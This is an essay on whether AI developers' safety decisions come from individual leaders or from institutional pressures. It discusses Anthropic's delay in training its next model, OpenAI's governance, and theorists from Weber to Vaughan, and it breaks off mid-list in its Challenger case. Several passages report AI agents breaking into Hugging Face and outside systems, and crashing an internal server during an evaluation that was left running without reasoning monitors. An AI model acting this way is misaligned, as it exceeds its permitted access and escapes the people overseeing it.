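# Individual versus institutional explanations of safety decisions at AI developers

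## What a safety decision is and who takes part in it

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They still make for themselves many of the decisions that affect whether those models cause serious harm, including when to train, what to release and how closely to monitor a model in use. Observers explain such decisions in two broad ways. Some look at the people who decided and the arguments they heard. Others look at the organisation, its rivals and its backers, and expect that different people in the same positions would have decided much the same.

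On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved training of its next model from November to January. It wanted at least six weeks to tighten security and improve alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV.

One explanation for the delay is what Amodei believed. He wrote that he was "convinced" the industry had to slow down, and the AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". The other explanation is Anthropic's situation, which might have led anyone running the company that autumn to delay. Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, several developers had admitted that their models had got into outside computer systems, and an outside evaluator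 had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. The technology blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, adds that the company had already told investors of a delay in October, as a business risk.

### Kinds of safety decision

A safety decision is a developer's choice about training, releasing, restricting or overseeing a model, or about safety staff, money and rules, where harm is at stake. The definition leaves out motive because the same decision can serve both safety and commercial goals. Anthropic's delay, for example, was partly meant to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, which a company would also want for commercial reasons. Counting only decisions made by sincerely worried people would settle the dispute in favour of individual explanations by definition.

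The main kinds, each with a case from 2026:

- Whether to train. OpenAI paused its own model training after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, as its chief executive Sam Altman recounts in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- Whether to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back to meet its safety standards.
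- How to restrict a model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will keep it out of research aimed at making the next one more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
- How much staff and computing power safety work gets. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving over a hundred more, Mynavi News reports.
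- What to promise in public. In February Anthropic (2026) issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its safety framework: a published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Meta replaced its own framework in April, with Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).
- Whom to let in to check. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes.
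- What law to support. Amodei wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and Zvi quotes him opposing a federal bill that would stop most stricter state rules.

AI developers make many safety decisions during ordinary development work and never announce them publicly. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists such decisions: whose ratings to use when a model learns from human feedback, how to settle disagreements between raters, what the model should refuse, and which harms to prioritize.

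Safety decisions also don't all come from senior leaders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructs the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a running evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Employees made these safety decisions in the course of their ordinary work.

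### Who has power over them

Formal power over a decision is a right, granted by a charter, contract or law, to make the decision, block it or choose who makes it. Informal power is anything else that affects the outcome, such as knowledge, money or a credible threat to leave.

A chief executive usually has plenty of both. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei. It would have to work through the directors it elects. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing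 the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's control of the board is less secure than its majority of seats suggests.

Boards mostly act on what managers bring them, though some decisions require their approval. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other developers are already causing. Under a later revision by Anthropic, the trust may also request outside review of those reports since April 2026.

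A board's safety committee can hold a veto. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit) controlled by a nonprofit. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describes this power as "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The scope of this right is unclear because OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety and security action.

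Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that on many other occasions the committee only asked for more data, which also held up the model. Because the committee has a veto, its requests for information can delay a model even when it doesn't formally ask for a delay.

Technical staff have few formal rights but most of the knowledge. They design the tests, read the results and choose what to report to senior people. Meta's earlier framework provided for a central review to keep "senior decision-makers" involved throughout a model's development, but they can only weigh the information they receive. Staff can also express their views publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the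 pace of AI development, as did OpenAI researchers.

Ordinary investors have little formal say at Anthropic. Buyers of its public shares get one vote per share, but the founders hold a majority of the votes. Google and Amazon hold shares that carry no general vote. Anthropic also plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage", according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted by Zvi. It has to cover those bills with revenue or new capital, however shareholders vote. A long product delay would therefore be harder to sustain than it would be for a company without such commitments.

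Large customers influence safety decisions mainly through what they buy. In 2025 Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies using its models in their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Restricting a model can therefore disrupt many businesses at once. Two directors who recently joined OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that Not For Private Gain describes as significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain calls this a possible conflict of interest but offers no evidence that either director has distorted a safety decision.

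Governments can influence safety decisions through laws, lawsuits and giving or withholding consent. OpenAI accepted the terms about its safety committee while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing its restructuring, and it must still give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. Much of governments' other influence is informal. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI later wrote that admitting outside evaluators would support its commitments under the accord. That sentence is not an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, although ITPro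 interprets it as one.

Some official pressure works against caution. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei first proposed a slowdown in September, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Institutions, organisations, structure and agency

An organisation, such as Anthropic, is a body with members and a boundary, and somebody can act in its name. An institution is a lasting pattern of rules, roles, routines and expectations that organises what people do. A company contains many institutions, such as the safety review that a model must pass before employees may use it. Wider institutions, such as the stock market or the custom of publishing a safety framework, also shape the company. Everyday English uses "institution" for any large organisation, which blurs an important distinction. An engineer who resigns leaves the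 organisation but may carry its routines and its sense of what is normal into the next job.

Structure is the arrangement of positions, rules, resources and incentives that people face when they make a decision. Agency is their capacity to act on their own reasons within that arrangement, or against it. Journalism about AI tends to emphasize agency. Big Technology, for instance, explains what drives Amodei and his business through his childhood and his parents' sense of right and wrong.

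Sarkar and Faik draw on institutional logics, a theory from organisation studies that makes it harder to treat structure as something outside the person and agency as the will inside. An institutional logic is a historical pattern of symbols and practices, including assumptions and values, through which people make sense of what they do. The theory distinguishes several orders of society, each with its own basis for judging a decision legitimate. That basis is share price in the market, personal expertise in a profession, and the firm's market position in a corporation.

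In choosing a release date, a safety researcher and a finance director may look at the same test results and each sincerely find a different choice plainly rational, because structure has shaped their judgement. Sarkar and Faik object to methodological individualism, the practice of taking the individual as the basic unit of explanation, because it leaves out how people came by their values. Their theory still gives people agency, since people also change the institutions that formed them.

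### Cause, change and blame

People who argue about a safety decision often treat what caused it, what would have changed it and who is to blame as a single question. The answers can be very different, as the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show.

The causes included the responders' advice to let the evaluation continue and a gap in supervision. OpenAI has monitors that check its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on those evaluations. These causes only partly overlap with the things that could have changed the outcome. More cautious responders might have stopped the test, as might a standing rule to halt any evaluation in which agents behave suspiciously, whoever was on duty. The board's safety committee might also have stopped it, if its approval right covers internal tests and someone had told it. Outsiders don't know whether the right covers such tests or whether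 anyone told the committee.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over what he called an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. The accusation assigns blame and also suggests a cause, since it faults a culture rather than a person. A court could hold the company liable without deciding whether another chief executive would have prevented the break-in.

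When a decision has more than one sufficient cause, a factor can also be a cause even though the decision would have been the same without it. Suppose that argument persuaded Amodei to delay training, but the stock-market listing and the summer's incidents would have pushed any chief executive into the same delay. Persuasion is then part of the decision's history, which can be enough for a historian. But anyone choosing between talking to the chief executive and working on the rules and incentives around the company also needs to know that Amodei would have delayed without being persuaded.

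Assigning credit, like assigning blame, can be confused with explaining a decision. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the same delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards. The complaint may be fair, but it is about how much praise the company deserves and doesn't settle whether a different leader would have kept to the November date.

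Three accounts compete over cause and change. None of them assigns blame by itself.

The humanist account explains safety decisions by people's choices and the arguments that persuade them, on the ground that people make institutions and can change them. Someone who holds this view would try to predict what Anthropic will do next by asking what its leaders believe and who might change their minds.

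According to the emergent-institution account, an organisation has its own stable tendencies, even if no member intends them, and these predict its decisions better than its members' beliefs do. People who hold this view study what the organisation has funded, rewarded and dropped in the past, and expect newcomers to end up acting much as their predecessors did.

According to the competitive-pressure account, outside pressure from rivals, investors and governments leaves a developer few workable choices, whoever leads it. This account often uses the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios applied to the AI companies in July 2026. In this dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down.

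## The case for individuals: people make institutions and can change them

The humanist account draws on an old argument about what counts as an explanation in the social sciences. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that sociologists should explain what a corporation does through the actions of particular people, because only people act from motives that an observer can understand. He didn't object to people speaking in ordinary talk of states and corporations as if they were persons who make plans, act and suffer losses. His rule for sociologists is the core of methodological individualism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*. Weber's French contemporary Émile Durkheim held the opposite view, that earlier social facts cause a social fact and anyone's state of mind does not, according to the encyclopedia's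 *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*.

"OpenAI paused its training" is shorthand, under Weber's rule, for what individual people did. Explaining the pause means finding out who ordered it, what they thought was happening, and why the engineers followed the order.

Methodological individualism leaves more room for culture than its critics often allow. Thomas Hobbes asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other, but Weber made no such assumption. A person's motives can come from a profession, a company or a friendship and still be that person's motives. Sarkar and Faik's complaint that methodological individualism leaves out how people came by their values therefore applies better to Hobbes than to Weber. Bulle (2025), in *What Is Methodological Individualism?*, likewise finds the idea that people act on socially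 constructed meanings in the work of the doctrine's founders.

The doctrine also doesn't require that anyone intended the outcome. The economist Friedrich Hayek described how a path forms in a wood. The first walker takes the easiest way through and flattens it slightly, which makes it a little easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. A release process at an AI developer could develop in the same way, with each team copying the checklist that the last team used to release its model on time. An individualist would explain the checklist by what each team wanted, and could accept that no one chose it for the company.

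J.W.N. Watkins, a philosopher who defended methodological individualism in the 1950s, distinguished "half-way" explanations from "rock-bottom" ones. A half-way explanation links one social fact to another, as when an economist relates inflation to unemployment. A rock-bottom explanation explains social facts by what people believed and did. Watkins granted that half-way explanations can be true. From this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Lars Udehn concluded that even if one can explain something through individuals, it doesn't follow that one should, especially when a half-way explanation is good enough for the purpose.

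That objection matters for predicting safety decisions. If AI developers who are short of money reliably shorten their safety tests, an outsider who knew this could predict the next shortened test without knowing who the managers are. *Methodological individualism today* (2012) defends only the modest part of the doctrine, that social things consist of what people do, which still allows one social fact to explain another. Even the prisoner's dilemma, which the competitive-pressure account relies on, belongs to the individualist tradition because it starts from each player's own choice, and it helped revive the doctrine in the 1980s.

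So Weber's and Watkins's arguments aren't enough to establish the humanist account. Its supporters also need to show that people can notice and change the arrangements they live under.

### Forgetting who made the rules

In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann explained why people rarely try to change institutions. Two people who live or work together form habits, and each learns what to expect from the other. They can still easily drop the arrangement, because they remember how it began. Then newcomers arrive (in the book, the pair's children) who never saw it begin and assume it is just how things are done. The original pair have to justify the arrangement to them, and doing so makes it seem more fixed to the pair as well. Berger and Luckmann used the word "reification" for the extreme case, in which people treat something they made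 as if it were a fact of nature or the will of God.

Berger and Luckmann thought institutions were real. Colleagues will punish someone who breaks a rule even if nobody remembers where the rule came from. But if Berger and Luckmann are right, people's feeling that a rule can't change is poor evidence that it can't. An engineer who joins an AI developer today may find a release review already in place, with forms, deadlines and a customary answer to most objections, but somebody wrote those forms, perhaps in a hurry and only three years ago.

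### Unger's "false necessity"

Roberto Mangabeira Unger, a Brazilian legal theorist at Harvard, took this line of thought much further in *False Necessity* (1987, reissued in 2004), where he tried to explain established social arrangements without denying that they could have been otherwise. Cui's *Introduction* to a selection of Unger's work begins with the idea of "society as artifact", which means that people made and imagined society, and no underlying natural order dictated its shape. Enlightenment thinkers had already held something like this, but in Unger's view they then went wrong by looking for laws of history.

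Unger next separates routines from the framework in which people carry them out. He calls this framework a "formative context", meaning the institutions and ideas that determine what people normally expect and what they fight over. Parties competing for votes every few years are following a routine. The constitution, property law and shared ideas about what politics is for belong to the formative context. Unger complained that social scientists who study only the routines see society as a "resigned insider" would.

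Like Marx, Unger separates framework from routine, but he thinks people can replace one part of a framework, or "formative context", and keep the rest, because the parts came together through accidents and political fights. Marx treated a framework such as capitalism as an indivisible whole with a place in a lawful sequence. Unger cites the constitutions that eighteenth-century liberals designed to keep power with educated and propertied men, and within which mass parties later grew. He also argues that small producers and cooperatives lost because their political opponents beat them, whereas radicals and conservatives alike usually thought economies of scale had doomed them.

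In *Politics*, Unger describes social stability as "frozen politics". If a framework is only the result of past conflicts, a new conflict can change it. Unger thinks people can do this piece by piece, without a revolution, because a dispute about a routine can always grow into a dispute about the framework. For example, two managers who argue over giving the testers an extra week may end up arguing over who should control the release date.

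Frameworks also differ in how easily people can change them. India's hereditary castes were very hard to change, feudal estates somewhat easier, and modern social classes easier still. Unger measures this by the distance between the ordinary activities that keep an arrangement going and the unusual ones that challenge it. Where the distance is small, people can change the rules in the course of normal business. According to Cui, two errors hide this possibility. A "structure fetishist" thinks that people can swap one framework for another but can never make frameworks more open to change. An "institutional fetishist" mistakes one accidental arrangement for the only possible form of an abstract idea, for example by assuming that any market economy needs present-day property law. It would be the second error to assume that advanced AI can only come from shareholder-owned companies in a hurry.

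For a company, the equivalent of Unger's measure is how far its people can deliberately change its rules and make the changes last. AI developers' rules look easy to change. Anthropic is on the third version of its safety framework, and OpenAI has changed its legal form. But the same ease probably lets a hurried executive weaken a safety promise as quickly as a persuasive researcher can strengthen it.

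In *Roberto Unger and the Politics of Empowerment*, the historian Perry Anderson (1992) grants that Unger's project is ambitious but finds two large faults in it. He objects that Unger never says where a formative context ends or which of its parts matter most. He also thinks Unger got some of the history wrong. For example, Unger's account of early empires has small peasants growing crops for the market, when most grew food for their own households and the larger estates sold the surplus.

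The vagueness is the more damaging fault for anyone who wants to predict what a company will do. Unger says any quarrel about a routine can escalate, but he gives no way to tell which quarrels will. The small producers, his favourite example of a lost cause, failed by his account because they threatened the established elites more than big business did, and the elites resisted them by force. He may be right that the small producers could have won, but someone predicting the outcome at the time would have done well to expect the elites to win.

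### From social theory to AI developers

This idea applies to AI without much of the theory behind it. Congress consists of the people who work in the Capitol, with their rules, habits, rituals and ways of dealing with each other, and a developer's safety review likewise consists of the people who run it. Their habits rest on assumptions about what is hard and easy. New technology upsets those assumptions, so a review designed for slowly improving models needs rebuilding once models improve fast, and somebody has to decide how.

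In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei starts his version of the argument from his own decision about whether to work on AI. He thought the danger depended on what builders did, while some people at the time imagined it as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how much anyone can see of its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

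This is a claim about what determines the risk, and the humanist account also needs a claim about what determines builders' choices. Someone who blames competition for everything could agree with Amodei that careless training is dangerous, and still think that any chief executive in his place would train carelessly. Amodei himself says that the risks depend on "the societies that govern it" as well as on builders, and most of his proposals are for legislation.

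### How individuals could make the difference

Before there is anyone to object, founders decide who holds the votes, whom to hire first and what the company is for, and later staff inherit those decisions. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by an AI investor, cites Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, both founded by people who had left OpenAI. Some of them said they wanted to create AI with different values on safety, and they designed their companies accordingly. Amodei traces Anthropic's founding to a theory that one careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. But the longer a founding choice lasts, the more it works like any other institution, shaping people who had no part in making it.

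Persuasion can matter a great deal where a few people make the largest decisions. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how he came to favour a slowdown. He argues that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says the situation changed because of the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing part in building its own successors, which had sped up progress since roughly the summer. He also used the essay to commit Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The training delay followed in November. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called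 in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Amodei stated a new belief before he acted on it, which fits the humanist account. But the head of every AI developer could see the two facts that convinced him. His openness to argument would explain more if other leaders had looked at the same facts and carried on as before.

Staff have influence because companies struggle to replace them. Brookings reports an experienced technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown by early 2025, but standout researchers were still earning $5 million a year or more. Staff who are this hard to replace can oppose military contracts, demand protection for whistleblowers and press executives to create new oversight bodies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff got him back by threatening to leave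 en masse.

That episode gives reason to doubt that powerful staff make for safer decisions, because the employees used their power against the body that was meant to restrain the company. Brookings also acknowledges limits to that power. No single employee may be able to stop a release, and executives control the training budgets, which can run to billions of dollars for one model. Employees who resign are replaced. The scarcity may not last, either. If AI does more of the work of building AI, a company will have less to fear from a walkout.

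One argument for doing safety work inside a developer is that employees can bargain without threatening to leave. The people who build new capabilities hate delay, because they can't recover the time that a safety review takes. They mind much less if a safety team uses 5% of the company's computing power, which slows them only slightly, and less still if the team works somewhere out of their way. Yet 5% of a leading developer's computing power is an enormous resource for alignment research. The safety team can therefore ask for things that inconvenience its colleagues little but help its own work a lot, and accept in return that the company will get some good publicity. Its members can openly say that a decision is wrong and carry on working, without talking themselves into approving of everything the company does. This requires people who think independently and don't give in easily to social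 pressure.

This is only a partial reply to the view that developers abandon safety work whenever it threatens their power. If a safety team succeeds by never interfering with the release date, its success doesn't show that individuals can change that date. A sceptic will add that the company has gained a reputation for safety while giving up little, and will stop supporting the team once it demands more. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than today's, but didn't deliver it. One answer is that breaking the promise harmed OpenAI more than keeping it would have, and that the upheaval on its board explains the change. If so, OpenAI might have kept the promise if its board had been more stable, and the humanist account depends on differences of this kind.

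One company's choice can spread when others copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals adopt it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of some good practice, which he calls X, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X.

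Amodei doesn't say what X was or which companies changed, and he has an obvious interest in the story. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic also has reason to praise whatever it values, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about X, though this does little harm if X is worth having.

A bigger problem is that staying in front speeds up the whole field. Amodei acknowledges this, and that the race to the top works best for the leading company. But he says it also works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for leading. If even the best safety practices in the industry fall far short of what is needed, the field will have sped up for too little improvement in safety.

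The clearest case of apparent imitation came after Amodei's September promise about evaluators. Altman wrote that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI later signed its agreements with four outside evaluators, but the White House accord had recommended similar steps in the meantime, so imitation alone can't explain those agreements.

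The race to the top depends only partly on individuals. Amodei compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Somebody has to start it by adopting a practice that nobody requires. After that, much of the pressure on other developers to follow comes from the market, and that pressure could lead a rival chief executive to adopt the practice without caring about it.

### Sincere leaders who are wrong

The humanist account is compatible with bad safety decisions because it doesn't assume that leaders are wise. The people running a company may sincerely want AI to go well and still harm that aim. They may be wrong about what would help, perhaps in ways that suit the company. They may pass on good news more readily than bad without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Or they may never have considered a consequence. Each of these explains the decision by what particular people believed or overlooked,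 and each suggests a remedy, such as better information, a blunter adviser or a different person in the job.

At Anthropic, this kind of honest error is a more plausible explanation than a plot by the leaders to hide a pursuit of profit from their staff. The company employs people who quit OpenAI in protest, and they would be hard to fool for long. Some failures fit neither explanation, as when a large company loses track of a task that no one in particular was responsible for.

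Biased beliefs are hard to identify from outside. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development would be undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That may well be true, but it also lets his company keep going, and a clear-sighted leader and a self-deceiving one could express it in the same words. If nearly everyone who runs such a company comes to believe something similar, the job explains the belief better than the individual's character does.

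### What the humanist account predicts

If the humanist account is right, a developer's safety decisions should change when its people change or when a new argument persuades them, even if its rivals, investors and finances stay the same. A new chief executive who thought the previous one reckless should hold models back for longer, and should still be doing so after a year or two. Similar companies whose leaders hold different beliefs should also behave differently, in ways that match those beliefs.

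These predictions would fail if new leaders kept making their predecessors' decisions, or if all the developers tightened and relaxed their safeguards together, whoever ran them. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, all publicly supported pacing AI development, but this doesn't settle the matter. Amodei's argument may have persuaded the others, or all three may have been responding to the same alarming events that summer. Their companies' actions when slowing down becomes expensive will be better evidence than the leaders' agreement.

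A fair test also needs the leaders' beliefs on record beforehand. Otherwise a supporter of the account can explain away any failed prediction by deciding that the leader never believed in caution. Amodei has made one usable statement, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Musk's statement is harder to use, because his whole reply to the September essay was "Dario is right", with no policy attached. If xAI carries on at full speed, that will count against the humanist account only if Musk meant those words and other forces decided the matter, and he may have meant little by them.

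## The case for emergent institutions: the organisation steers its members

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in early 2026 that the leaders and staff of an AI developer can be entirely sincere about safety without much effect on what the company does. He accepts that the safety work is real and influences the company to some extent. He includes in it the alignment and control researchers, the company's image of itself as responsible, its leaders' self-image, its safety projects and policies, and its public positions on regulation. But when any of these seriously conflicts with the company's power or its progress towards more capable models, he expects the company to bend or discard it every time.

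On this model, a company will fund safety research that takes a small share of its budget, even if the sum is large in absolute terms, but it won't fund a promising project that would take resources from training bigger models. Ruthenis's example is the computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and didn't deliver. Safety policies last until they would delay a very profitable release, and he thinks this has already happened to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company adds safety features that don't change a product's basic design. Anthropic has written a "constitution" describing the character it wants its model Claude to have, and it holds exit interviews with models. Ruthenis regards both as pleasant extras. The company will publicly support regulation, or even say it would like to pause, as long as saying so requires little sacrifice. If it gets a real chance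 to accept binding rules or cooperate with a rival, it won't take it, and people inside will find reasons why that was the responsible choice.

An organisation can steer its members without anyone in it being cynical. Ruthenis thinks that the people who approve safety budgets mostly don't see them as small concessions to keep staff happy and the press friendly. But he argues that an outsider who models the company as if they did will still predict its decisions fairly well. He grants that some safety projects make no sense as profit-seeking or publicity, and he takes them as genuine. He thinks they survive because they cost too little for anyone to bother stopping them.

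Ruthenis calls the thing that does the stopping "Pythian", meaning a company's overall tendency to keep whatever adds to its power and drop whatever threatens it. The word comes from Pythia, the British philosopher Nick Land's name for an intelligence that values only gaining more power. Ruthenis compares this tendency to a sea monster that acts on a few harmless instincts towards responsibility until one of them gets in its way. The tendency doesn't reside in any one department or secret committee, and the same manager may act responsibly at times and serve the company's pursuit of power at others. This makes it hard to see from inside, where colleagues are kind and every change of policy comes with a good reason.

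Ruthenis asked whether anything in the previous four years had contradicted his model. The only costly safety choice he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use Claude. The dispute shifted his view somewhat, and he named outcomes that would shift it further. A reader replied with other possible exceptions. The reader called the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 a mild break with the model, since the company came out of it well but that wasn't guaranteed. The reader added that xAI's Grok follows some of Elon Musk's whims, and that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers give away their models' weights. A pure power-seeker might do neither, though the reader granted that safety wasn't exactly the motive.

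Grok is an awkward example for Ruthenis even though it has little to do with safety. If one owner's whims can steer a developer, an owner with different whims could presumably steer it towards caution. A friendly amendment to the model would allow for this by treating power as more than a single quantity. A company often has to choose between, say, the goodwill of a government and the goodwill of its recruits, without being able to tell which will bring more power in the end. In such cases it can choose according to how it sees itself. The more often developers face such choices, the bigger a concession this is to the humanist account, and in a fast-moving industry they could face them often.

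If Ruthenis is right, solving the technical problem of controlling AI wouldn't be enough. He expects that developers with obedient superhuman systems would keep fighting each other and that the rest of humanity would die as collateral damage.

### Order that nobody designed

A company could steadily pursue something that none of its members is pursuing, and social theorists have long had ways to explain this. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble on arrangements that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the first man to put himself under a leader did not know that he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination.

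Ferguson also warned against giving founders too much credit. He thought Romulus and Lycurgus, the legendary lawgivers of Rome and Sparta, were more likely leading figures among many people already inclined to the same institutions, and that the results were seen as a plan only afterwards. The same doubt applies to accounts of Anthropic's founding. The people who left OpenAI to start it already agreed about a good deal, so its early rules may owe more to what they had in common than to any one founder's design.

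Hayek (1964), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, turned Ferguson's remark into a general distinction. A *spontaneous order*, such as a language or a market, forms when many people follow some common rules, each responding to what they know. An *organisation* is an order that somebody deliberately arranges for a particular end. Hayek compared a spontaneous order to the pattern iron filings form on paper above a magnet. Anyone who knows the rule the filings follow can predict the pattern's general shape, but not where a given filing will end up.

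Hayek classed business firms as organisations rather than spontaneous orders, but he added that even an organiser has to govern mostly by rules, because the organiser wants people to use knowledge that he doesn't have. In the most complex organisations, specific decisions settle little more than who does which job. An AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI is surely one of these. Its chief executive can appoint a head of safety testing but can't know what every tester has noticed, so the way people test, and what they come to regard as a pass, largely emerge among the testers.

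Hayek's argument also weakens the humanist account's inference that people can remake what people made. In a later essay, *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), he traced the problem to an ancient Greek habit of dividing everything into the natural and the artificial. A customary rule in a company fits neither category, because people made it but nobody designed it. There may therefore be no designer to persuade and no plan to amend. Unger would answer that people can still change the rule once they notice it, which is often true, but they have to notice it first.

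Hayek's work doesn't imply that an unplanned order will be bad, and he mostly admired the ones he studied. He said only that when people follow a common rule, such as preferring a larger income, the result isn't necessarily beneficial. Explaining why an AI developer's unplanned tendencies would lead towards power requires a more specific argument.

### Why organisations in one field grow alike

Part of the explanation may lie outside the company. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) asks why organisations in the same field are so similar. DiMaggio and Powell thought that governments and professions had mostly replaced market competition as the cause. Paradoxically, they argued, rational people make their organisations more and more alike while trying to change them.

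DiMaggio and Powell identified three processes that make organisations alike. In the coercive process, organisations conform because a government or another body they depend on expects it. In the mimetic process, managers who are unsure what works copy an organisation that seems successful. In the normative process, members of a profession take the same ideas of good practice into every job because they had the same training.

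All of these processes are easy to imagine among AI developers. The White House accord of September 2026 asked six companies for similar internal controls. Nobody knows for certain how to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a new safety team has good reason to start from another company's document. Researchers also move between the companies and take their habits with them. These processes could account for much of the resemblance between the developers' safety frameworks, even if no leader was persuaded of anything. A company can also adopt a practice because outsiders expect it of a responsible company, which helps its reputation whether or not the practice works.

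This claim differs from the one in race models, where rivals pressure each other into their choices. DiMaggio and Powell would expect developers to converge even on practices that give no competitive advantage. But Beckert (2010) shows that the same three mechanisms can also make organisations diverge, and argues that the difficulty is in specifying when each outcome occurs. Until someone does that for AI developers, the theory can explain similar frameworks after the fact but could not have predicted, for instance, Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

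### How NASA came to launch Challenger

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case of an organisation leading careful people into a dangerous decision. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. It broke apart because the O-rings failed. These were rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the sections of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

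The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger case because she wanted to study an organisation that broke rules, and the official report seemed to describe managers who had gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She changed her mind after reading the original records. For example, the investigating commission had taken NASA's formal waivers as a sign of recklessness, when they were an established procedure. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that the supposed violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules".

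She found a cycle that NASA went through again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as hot gas having eroded an O-ring, which the design didn't allow. This first happened on the shuttle's second flight.
2. NASA officially recorded the problem as a possible danger.
3. Engineers studied the evidence. They calculated a safety margin and concluded that the seal could stand even more damage than it had suffered.
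4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

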